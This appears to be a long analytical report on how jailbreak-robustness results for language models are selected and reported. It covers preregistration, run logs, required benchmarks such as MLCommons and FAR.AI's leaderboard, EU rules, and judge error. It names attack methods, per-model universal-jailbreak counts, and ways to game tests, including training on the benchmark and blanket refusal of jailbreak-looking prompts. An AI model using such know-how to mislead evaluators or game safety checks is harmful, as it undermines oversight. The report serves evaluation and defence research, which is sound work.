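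COMPare had no unregistered trials to compare against, so it can't show whether registration reduces switching. It also didn't test whether the changes made treatments look better. An earlier review that Goldacre and colleagues cite found eight studies that had looked at this, where switching favored statistically significant results in half the trials. Still, Goldacre and colleagues could count the changes only because the trials had plans, and nobody can do the same for most papers on jailbreak defenses.

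### Preregistration in AI so far

Machine learning researchers have experimented with preregistration for years, but it has not become standard practice. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) mentions several workshops that accepted only preregistered work, held at major conferences including NeurIPS. However, *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that AI research venues do not require preregistration.

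*Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) had practicing machine learning researchers try a short preregistration template on an example prediction task. Interviews with them suggested that several might have produced biased estimates of their models' performance without it. This is encouraging, but a small interview study can't show how often the template would prevent bias in published work.

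Several studies from 2026 show that preregistration can work for experiments on language models. In the one closest to this subject, *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) predicted that a model's pretraining data would affect which jailbreaks work on it at least as much as its pretraining random seed. They tested 150 small models and found the reverse. Changing the seed lowered the correlation between two models' vulnerabilities by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowered it by only another 0.032. They published the failed prediction alongside the successful ones and listed the rules they had changed during the study. They had also predicted that their judge would agree with human labels on at least 90% of refusal decisions, and reported that it agreed on 88% in that check.

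*IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark of what language models leave out of medical answers, shows why it is useful to record departures from a registered plan. The plan excluded empty responses from one test, but the researchers later gave GPT-5.2's empty responses a high harm score. The paper discloses this change in a table, which also shows that under the original rule, five of the six models would have met the test's standard and GPT-5.2 would have missed it (p = 0.08). Either rule might be defensible, but readers can see the change and how it affected the result.

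*Not One Belief* (2026), a study of how chatbots express confidence, reported that both of its original registered hypotheses failed. It labeled most of its other findings exploratory.

These researchers were not defending a product, so a failed prediction probably did them little harm. There seems to be no public case yet of a developer preregistering the jailbreak tests for a system card. According to Carro and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, uses preregistration and has said that it speeds up evaluations. Carro and colleagues applied their protocol to five existing studies and one hypothetical one. These examples show that the protocol can accommodate many kinds of evaluation, but not that it changes what people publish.

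### Attackers who adapt

A good attacker changes approach after each refusal, so nobody can write out the whole attack beforehand. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning for Health* (2019) similarly argued that developing models is too exploratory for researchers to copy preregistration directly from medicine.

The best approach is to register the attack procedure and its budget. For PAIR, the plan can specify the model that rewrites the requests, its instructions and the number of rounds. For human attackers, it can state how many people will take part, what experience they have, how long they get and what they know about the defense. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* suggests the same approach for tuning a model, where the plan can specify the tuning method but not the final settings.

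Chang and colleagues' results give another reason to register a search for attacks instead of a single attack. They tested 91 attack templates. When a model was pretrained again on the same data, the best template was still the best in only 27% of comparisons. A defense author who registers only the strongest attack on last year's model might be registering a weak attack on this year's. The models were small, so the figure for leading models could be different.

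This answer works less well for human attackers, because 40 hours from experts is a much harder test than 40 hours from beginners. A plan can also become an excuse for leaving out unplanned results. If a defense author discovers a stronger attack halfway through the study, they should report it and label it as unplanned, because it is what readers most need to know.

### Testing before registering

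Developers normally test a model for months before release. By the time they register a plan, they may already know which tests will give low scores. How much the plan still helps depends on why those scores are low.

A preregistered run on new prompts will correct scores that were low by luck. It won't help if the developer has learned which benchmark is easiest and registers that one.

One remedy is to log every run automatically, so that the final report shows what the developer tested before registering. Another is to have an outsider keep the plan and choose the final prompts, which the developer sees only after the model can no longer be changed. Carro and colleagues suggest specifying from the start which tests are for development and which are for the finished model.

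Authors can also preregister a test on a model that doesn't exist yet. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) studied this for research that uses language models to label data, where a researcher might try different configurations until one gives the desired finding. Of the configurations that produced a spurious finding with one model, 17 of 23 in one task and 32 of 44 in another did not produce one with the next model. In the paper's own preregistered run, six of seven did not.

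Preregistration could work well for academic defense authors, who can promise to test their defense on the next open-weight model from another organization. It wouldn't stop a developer from testing its own next model privately before release. It also wouldn't remove the advantage of using a benchmark that is easy for every model.

A registration's time stamp doesn't necessarily show that the plan came before the results. The registration for *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, is dated before the paper was posted, but the researchers could have finished the analysis before registering the plan. A stronger record would also date the first test run.

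A developer that doesn't want to reveal its tests can register its plan privately. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) registered its plan under an embargo and recorded the file's hash, a short code that would change if anyone edited the file. *PRML*, a funding proposal for software that hashes and time-stamps evaluation criteria, acknowledges that this proves only that the criteria came before the result, not that the result is correct. As of late August 2026, the software's developer had not completed a paid pilot.

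Secret plans also create a new way to cheat, because an author could deposit ten and later reveal only the one that the results support. A registry could prevent this by publishing every plan automatically when its embargo ends, or by showing how many plans each author has deposited.

### Who would check the plan

COMPare suggests that publishing plans and hoping someone checks them isn't enough. Goldacre and colleagues needed between one and seven hours per trial to find the discrepancies. They then sent the journals 58 correction letters, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received. All five journals had endorsed guidelines that require authors to report planned outcomes and explain any changes.

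Checks would be more reliable if publication depended on them. A conference could require a table like the one in *IatroBench*, with the planned tests next to those the researchers ran, and reject papers that leave out a planned result. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends that conferences and journals at least ask authors to justify not preregistering, and that reviewers ask how many configurations the authors tried. A jailbreak plan should also be easier to check than a clinical trial's. Harbor's plan lists 24 ASRs, and a simple script could report which of them are missing from the paper.

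None of this helps much with system cards, because developers publish them without an editor's approval. A developer can ignore its own plan unless a buyer, a regulator or someone else with influence insists that the developer follow it.

Preregistration would prove that a developer chose its tests before running them, but the plan can still consist of easy tests. A developer testing GPT-5.1 could register only DeepInception, TAP and AIM, publish every result and report perfect resistance, although Fang and colleagues found other attacks that usually succeed against the model.

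Registered reports have an advantage because reviewers see the plan early enough to ask for stronger attacks. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* gives independent evaluators the similar role of judging whether a test's design can support the intended claim. Without such review, someone other than the developer would have to choose the tests.

### Publishing every run, banning withdrawals and reporting the full range

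If developers published a log of every run, readers could see the results that a selective report leaves out. This wouldn't require anyone to predict which tests will matter, so it suits exploratory work better than preregistration does. But readers may not know whether the log is complete, since a developer could run an embarrassing test on another computer and never record it. Logs are more credible when the testing software creates them automatically and an outsider stores them.

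Some of the infrastructure for sharing runs already exists. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) combined a community repository of evaluation runs with other records and examined about 102,000 results from 635 benchmarks. They found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce the result, and that 98.2% of model–benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Where several organizations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in about half the cases. Even a complete log would therefore be of little use if it recorded scores without their settings.

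Unlike preregistration, a ban on withdrawing scores requires an outside host to run the test. Singh and colleagues proposed such a ban for Chatbot Arena, and the host of a jailbreak benchmark could adopt the same rule. The host would keep the prompts private, run each submitted system and publish every score. Nobody would have to compare a paper with its preregistered plan, because the submitter would never control the results.

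The ban would cover only results from that host, though. A developer could test several versions on similar public prompts and submit only the one that did best. A developer that expected a bad score could choose not to submit, which might leave the leaderboard with mostly strong systems.

Full-range reporting means publishing results for every defensible choice instead of just one. For Harbor, that would be all 24 ASRs, which might range from 3% to 41%. Readers would see that the 3% is unusual, whether or not the authors had a plan. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* recommends extensive checks of this kind for studies without a plan.

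Regrading saved responses takes few resources. Beyer and colleagues recommend using several popular judges and checking about 100 responses by hand for each new attack or defense. If authors also publish the verdict on every attempt, readers can apply other aggregation rules. *Rigor in AI* (2025) recommends both preregistration and more detailed results of this kind. Covering many attacks takes far more resources, although measures such as the Variant Sensitivity Measure and Union Coverage can summarize the settings that authors did try.

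The authors still decide which choices count as defensible. They could leave out a strict judge or add several weak attacks, and the resulting range would look thorough but be too low. Reporting the full range therefore works better when the authors register the list of choices first. Reporting the full range also makes preregistration less risky for them, because they don't have to guess the single best judge or number of attempts before running the test.

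## Whether a required set of benchmarks would help

A developer can preregister easy tests, run them honestly and publish every result. A required set of benchmarks would prevent this by making everyone who reports results run and publish the same tests. A government or a large buyer could impose one on AI companies, and a conference could require one for defense papers.

### The case for common tests

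In the earlier example, a model has a true attack success rate (ASR) of 10% on each of ten 100-prompt benchmarks. A developer who publishes only the lowest score will report about 5.7% on average. If a rule requires the developer to report one benchmark chosen in advance, the published score will average 10%. If the benchmarks differ in difficulty, the required one may be unusually easy, which would make the absolute score a poor guide to the model's safety. Comparisons between competitors would still be fairer than if each picked its own benchmark, because all of them would take the same test.

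A required set also makes a missing result more informative. In the earlier calculation with invented numbers, a missing benchmark raised the probability that a developer was selecting results only from 50% to 53%, because honest developers leave out most benchmarks anyway. Suppose that a rule requires the benchmark, and that 5% of honest developers and 50% of selective ones still omit it. The probability becomes

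$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.05} \approx 0.91$$

These numbers are invented too, but it seems safe to assume that honest developers would rarely skip a test they had to publish.

### Four ways to write the rule

"Required benchmarks" could mean at least four different things.

- Fixed public tests. The rule names published benchmarks, such as HarmBench or JailbreakBench, and developers run them. This is cheap, and outsiders can repeat the tests. But developers can practice on the requests, or run the test several times and publish the best run.
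- A common set run by an outsider. An independent body runs the same test on every system and publishes the scores, usually keeping part of the test secret. Developers have the least room to select results, but the outsider needs money and access to the systems, and readers have to trust it.
- A minimum standard. Every model has to resist a defined group of attacks. This tells a buyer which models to avoid, but may not distinguish between those that pass.
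- A duty to test without named tests. Developers have to test their safeguards and report on them, but they decide how. They keep their choice of yardstick, although the rule can still oblige them to report everything they ran.

A rule can combine these, for example by having an outsider check whether models meet a minimum standard.

### The MLCommons benchmark

The MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0, published in October 2026, is an example of a common set run by an outsider. Maple and colleagues ranked open-weight chat models by downloads over the previous month and took the most popular, with at most one per company in each of two size classes, which gave them ten systems. They report that two dropped out because the service hosting them changed its catalog, which left eight.

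They chose 264 requests from about 12,000 public AILuminate prompts, 24 for each of 11 hazards. They looked for requests that at least two of 12 trial systems had answered unsafely but most had handled safely. They implemented 12 attacks and analyzed 11, after finding that a limitation of their judge affected the other one.

The overall rise in unsafe responses, from 11.08% to 18.65%, hides much larger differences between hazards.

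| Hazard | Unsafe without attack | Unsafe under attack | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | +15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | +14.20 |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | +4.08 |
| Privacy | 17.71% | 20.60% | +2.89 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |

Attacks were most effective on the topics where models had most reliably refused plain requests. A developer who tested only plain requests about violent crime would have reported almost perfect safety. However, the figures without an attack come from small samples. The 1.56% unsafe response rate represents three unsafe responses out of 192, from 24 requests to each of eight systems.

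The three systems that looked safer under attack were Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6. Maple and colleagues suggest that this may reflect judge errors, refusals triggered by the style of a jailbreak, or harmless answers from a model that didn't understand the disguised request. In the last case, the model's apparent resistance could disappear in a more capable successor.

The judge is the weakest part of the benchmark. Maple and colleagues compared its labels with human labels on 859 responses and found that it missed 16.4% of the unsafe responses and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. They tuned it to miss few unsafe responses and accepted more false alarms.

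These error rates can't apply to the main results. A judge that flags 37.9% of safe responses and 83.6% of unsafe ones would flag at least 37.9% of any large set, but this judge flagged only 18.65% of responses under attack. The 859 responses were probably harder to judge than those in the benchmark. Readers therefore can't use the published error rates to correct the scores, though the correction could be large. If the judge flagged 10% of safe responses with and without attacks, and still missed 16.4% of unsafe ones, the real share of unsafe responses would be about 1.5% without an attack and 11.8% with one.

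Maple and colleagues also withhold the attacks and most details of the judge, but they describe the general categories of attack and keep full records for authorized reviewers. They don't publish each system's results for individual hazards either, because they can't yet give margins of error that account for the judge's mistakes.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard and minimum standard

In July 2026, FAR.AI combined an outsider-run test with a minimum standard. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of flagship models from four companies on 360 harmful requests, with 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

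They collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. Software assembled 1,000 of these at random, and one experienced tester designed the other 500. They call an attack a universal jailbreak if it succeeds on at least 54 of the 72 requests (75%) in any one domain. To save money, they first tried each attack on eight requests per domain, then on 24, and dropped it from any domain where it succeeded on fewer than half.

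| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

The $14,000 figure comes from FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It is a statistical lower limit, because universal jailbreaks could exist even if 1,000 random attacks include none. If 0.3% of all possible combinations were universal jailbreaks, a random sample of that size would still miss them all about 5% of the time. The costs are also for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are more useful for comparing models than as real prices.

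Under the Minimal Standard built on these tests, no known or easily found attack of this kind should reliably get a model to help with weapons or cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues say that a model that fails lacks defenses other companies already use, but that passing doesn't necessarily make it secure. They left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, which can work much better on well-defended models but cost more to run. They also didn't check whether the harmful answers were accurate.

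Their judge errs in the opposite direction from MLCommons's. In a validation sample, it wrongly counted only 2.3% of failed attacks as successful but missed 23.6% of successful ones. If those error rates applied to every attack, an attack would need a true success rate of about 98% to reach the 75% threshold on average, and one that always worked would still miss it about a third of the time.

In biology, the judge missed 33% of successes. At that rate, even a perfect attack would score only about 67% on average, yet the expert attacks included ten universal biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3, so the judge probably misses fewer successes when an attack produces clear, detailed answers. Still, a count of zero in biology is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed some jailbreaks, but argue that this doesn't change the comparison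 between models. They are probably right, since the count was 385 for one model and zero for another.

### What the European rules require

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose AI models. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to meet those duties, and the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on safety. That part requires testing but doesn't name specific tests, though its reporting rules are fairly strict.

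| Question | What companies that sign the code agree to |
|---|---|
| Which tests? | State-of-the-art evaluations, with benchmarks and red-teaming (simulated attacks) given only as examples |
| Which judge? | Any, as long as they describe how they scored the evaluation |
| How robust must safeguards be? | "Sufficiently robust" against jailbreaks and other attacks, with no maximum ASR |
| Which results must they report? | All those relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks |
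| What evidence must they include? | At least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation |
| Who tests? | The company and, with some exceptions, independent outside evaluators |
| Who receives the report? | The EU's AI Office |

The duty to report all relevant results addresses selective reporting more directly than a list of tests would. A company that ran eight jailbreak tests on a serious risk and reported only the best three would break its commitment if the other five were relevant. Companies must also explain how scores differ between model versions and test settings. However, each company makes the first decision about which results are relevant, and sending a report to the AI Office doesn't by itself give the public anything to compare.

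The five random samples could expose a bad judge, but they may be too few. If a judge wrongly clears 10% of responses, the samples will include at least one of these mistakes only about 41% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples.

Under one exception, a company doesn't need outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that already qualifies as a safe reference. This depends partly on whether the new model scores no higher than the reference on capability benchmarks, apart from minor increases. The code doesn't name the benchmarks, so a company could favor ones on which its new model shows little improvement, though it must also have no other reason to expect materially greater risk.

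The code wouldn't cover most people who publish jailbreak scores. Its drafters assumed that about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the underlying obligations, and academic defense authors aren't among them. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies can also show compliance in other ways, and enforcement would begin on August 2, 2026. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, suggested in July 2025 that the code could still shape expectations for advanced AI worldwide. Some other governments' AI rules may name tests or set thresholds where the EU code doesn't.

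The drafters had good reason not to name a benchmark. The JRC, the European Commission's research center, describes safety benchmarks as still in development. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* warns that there is no agreed way to judge whether these safeguards work or to compare them between models. This is a reason to create a common test, but also a reason not to write today's tests into law.

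### Goodhart's law and training to the test

According to Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to push it in a particular direction. If a city pays its police for a lower crime rate, officers may prevent more crimes, but they may also record fewer of the crimes that occur. Yu and colleagues cite this law and the similar Campbell's law when they warn that fixed metrics for AI safety encourage gaming.

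The simplest way to game a jailbreak benchmark is to train the model on the test. Suppose a model has an attack success rate of 20% on both a public benchmark and new requests of the same kind. Its developer trains it to refuse the public requests, and the rate falls to 2% on the benchmark and 15% on new requests. The model is now safer, but the published score overstates the improvement, which is 18 points on the benchmark and only five on new requests.

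Requiring a set of benchmarks would probably make this worse, because every developer would want good scores on the same ones. It could also draw effort away from risks the set doesn't cover. Yu and colleagues found that 81% of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed test only predefined, known risks, and warn that systems optimized for such risks often remain vulnerable to unexpected ones.

The usual way to stop developers from training on a test is to keep it secret. Scale Labs, for example, uses some private prompts in its FORTRESS leaderboard to prevent contamination. MLCommons hides its attacks and its judge's configuration, but it took the original requests for v1.0 from a public set. A developer could train a model to refuse all of the roughly 12,000 public prompts, although this training might not help much once an attack disguises them. Maple and colleagues plan to use private prompts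 in the next version of the MLCommons benchmark.

Tests are harder to keep secret when a company hosts its own model, because the company's computers receive every prompt. Maple and colleagues left out closed models partly for this reason. Companies that sign the EU code promise not to train on outside evaluators' tests without permission, but outsiders could not easily tell whether a company had kept this promise.

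A secret test also makes it harder for readers to find bad questions. Chouldechova and colleagues needed to read a set of supposedly harmful requests to show that some were harmless. Letting authorized reviewers inspect the test is a reasonable compromise, as long as some of them have no stake in the results.

A developer can also game a secret test by making the model refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, even if the request inside is harmless. In principle, such a model could get an excellent score on the MLCommons benchmark. Maple and colleagues recognize the problem and may test for such refusals separately in future. Scale Labs already ranks models by how much potentially harmful content they produce and, alongside the ranking, shows how often they refuse harmless requests. Any required set of benchmarks should include a similar measure of these refusals.

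### Keeping the tests up to date

Fixed attacks become less useful as tests once developers learn to block them. A rule written in 2023 might have required testing against DeepInception and TAP, which were new then but never succeeded against GPT-5.1 in Fang and colleagues' tests.

The body that runs the set can replace old attacks, but then scores from different versions are no longer comparable. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* introduced v0.5 of its benchmark in October 2025. Jailbreaks raised the rate of unsafe responses by 19.8 percentage points in v0.5 and by 7.57 points in v1.0. Maple and colleagues warn against reading this difference as a large improvement in safety, because the systems, requests, attacks and judge all changed. Among the three smaller systems in v1.0, the average rise was about 21 points.

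Running the old and new versions on a few of the same systems would fix most of this. If a model's attack success rate is 8% on the old version and 20% on the new one, readers know the test got harder. Testers could also keep some old attacks in each new version, which would show whether a developer has stopped defending against them. Old attacks can't stay secret forever, and both measures add cost, but much less than designing a new benchmark would.

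Laws are slower to update than benchmarks, so a list of required tests written into law could become outdated. A law could instead require developers to run the current version of a named test, or name a body to choose the tests, but this would give a lot of authority to whoever maintains the test or chooses which ones to require.

### Passing and stopping there

A developer that meets a minimum standard may see little reason to improve further. Better safeguards can't currently improve Anthropic's or OpenAI's results for universal jailbreaks on FAR.AI's leaderboard, because neither Claude Fable 5 nor GPT-5.6 Sol had any.

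Because of the 75% threshold, a developer can also improve its result by making an attack only slightly less effective. If a developer reduces an attack's success rate from 80% to 70%, the attack no longer counts as universal, but it still works on about 50 of the 72 requests. A developer could in theory pass by doing this for every attack.

One solution is to publish the attack success rate for every attack alongside the pass-or-fail result. Even the number of universal jailbreaks is more informative than pass or fail. For example, Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5 would both fail under a pass-or-fail rule, but the expert attacks included ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. In each of the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3, or more.

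FAR.AI also plans to raise the standard as attacks and defenses improve. This would help if it happens often enough, but a standard that a law or purchasing contract relies on may be hard to raise. Companies that have just met it would have a reason to object.

A minimum standard could still be worth having even if some developers do no more than it requires. Attackers can choose the least protected model, so bringing the weakest models up to the level of their competitors may prevent more harm than slightly improving the strongest. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems. That would affect only companies that want to sell to governments, but it wouldn't need a new law covering every developer.

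### When everyone uses the same judge

A mistake by a required judge can affect every score in the field, whereas mistakes vary when developers choose their own judges. MLCommons tries to limit the effect by grading each system relative to a reference system, on the theory that errors common to both will partly cancel.

The judge's errors don't cancel well when most of them are false alarms. Suppose the reference system gives unsafe responses 2% of the time and another system 8%. The second system's rate is four times as high, which earns the lowest grade, "Poor". Now suppose the judge catches every unsafe response but also flags 10% of the safe ones from both systems. The measured rates are about 11.8% and 17.2%, and the ratio falls to about 1.5, just under the cutoff for "Good". The false alarms have moved the second system up two grades.

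One advantage of a common judge is that testers who save every response can regrade all the systems at once if they later find a fault in the judge. They should also have people check responses from each system, because a judge that misreads one company's style of refusal will distort the ranking. In FAR.AI's sample, the judge missed 24.7% of successful attacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 23.0% on Grok 4.3. That difference is far too small to explain the results, but it could matter when comparing two models with similar scores.

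Requiring two judges would make errors easier to spot. Developers would want to advertise the lower score, so the rule should require them to publish both scores.

### Filters, settings and access

A rule that fixes the prompts, attacks and judge must also specify whether developers test the model alone or with its added protections. MLCommons tested models without added filters. FAR.AI tested hosted models through their companies' interfaces, so its results include whatever protections the companies had switched on. A company could do well on one test and badly on the other. If the rule allows either, companies will presumably pick the one with the lower ASR.

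Other settings are easy to overlook. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* says that FAR.AI tested the four models under identical conditions, but the technical report lists some differences. Timm and colleagues first tested Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at medium reasoning effort, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 at high effort. They also set a much lower limit on the length of Gemini's answers than on the other models' answers.

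These differences probably didn't affect the ranking. More reasoning usually makes a model harder to jailbreak, so the lower setting should have made the two best models look weaker. The shorter limit may have cut off fewer than 0.1% of answers. But a developer running the same test on its own model would have a reason to choose settings that favor that model, and readers might not notice.

A company could also strengthen its filters during a test and relax them afterwards. Testers can guard against this by using ordinary accounts and repeating the test without warning, but this may break the company's terms of use. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that probing a model for harmful answers violates developers' usage policies and that legal protections for researchers may not clearly cover jailbreaks. Maple and colleagues say they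 left out closed models partly because adversarial testing might be banned.

A law that requires a test run by an outsider should also give the outsider permission to run it. Similarly, signatories of the EU code promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally can't delay publication of the findings for more than 30 business days. They also agree to give some evaluators access to the model version with the fewest safeguards, which could show how much the outer filters contribute.

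### Who writes the list

The choice of tests affects which companies look good. FAR.AI covers weapons and cyberattacks, while MLCommons also covers hate, self-harm and other everyday risks. Maple and colleagues criticize the narrower scope because general-purpose products face these risks too. A developer whose model handles requests about weapons well but requests about self-harm badly would prefer FAR.AI's tests. FAR.AI's priorities are defensible because the harms it tests for could be catastrophic, but a government that adopted only its tests would be adopting those priorities.

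Test designers may also have ties to the companies they test. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disclose that FAR.AI, which Gleave leads, tests models before their release. The MLCommons team includes someone from Google DeepMind, and the benchmark covers two Google models. Neither fact shows that anyone skewed the results. MLCommons picked its systems by a written rule based on download counts, which makes favoritism harder, and FAR.AI reported one of its worst results for Google. A rule that excluded everyone with industry experience might produce a worse benchmark, because they are often the people who know how to build these tests.

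Outside testers can make mistakes even without a conflict of interest. Maple and colleagues had meant to exclude any model used to create or tune the attacks, but later found that Qwen 2.5 7B had been used for both, so its score may be unfairly bad. They disclosed this and calculated that removing the affected attack wouldn't change the model's grade. If a test is legally required, companies should be able to appeal such errors, but the testers should publish the original score and the correction together.

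If several organizations ran the required tests, each would have less power, but developers could again choose, to some extent, which results to report. F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, from the security company F5, ranks Grok 4.7 High third, while FAR.AI found Grok 4.5 the easiest of its four main models to jailbreak. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the newer version may be safer and the two organizations run different tests. But Grok's developer could cite F5's ranking and leave out FAR.AI's finding. To prevent this, a rule that accepts several tests would need to require the results of all of them, or assign one to each developer before anyone sees a score.
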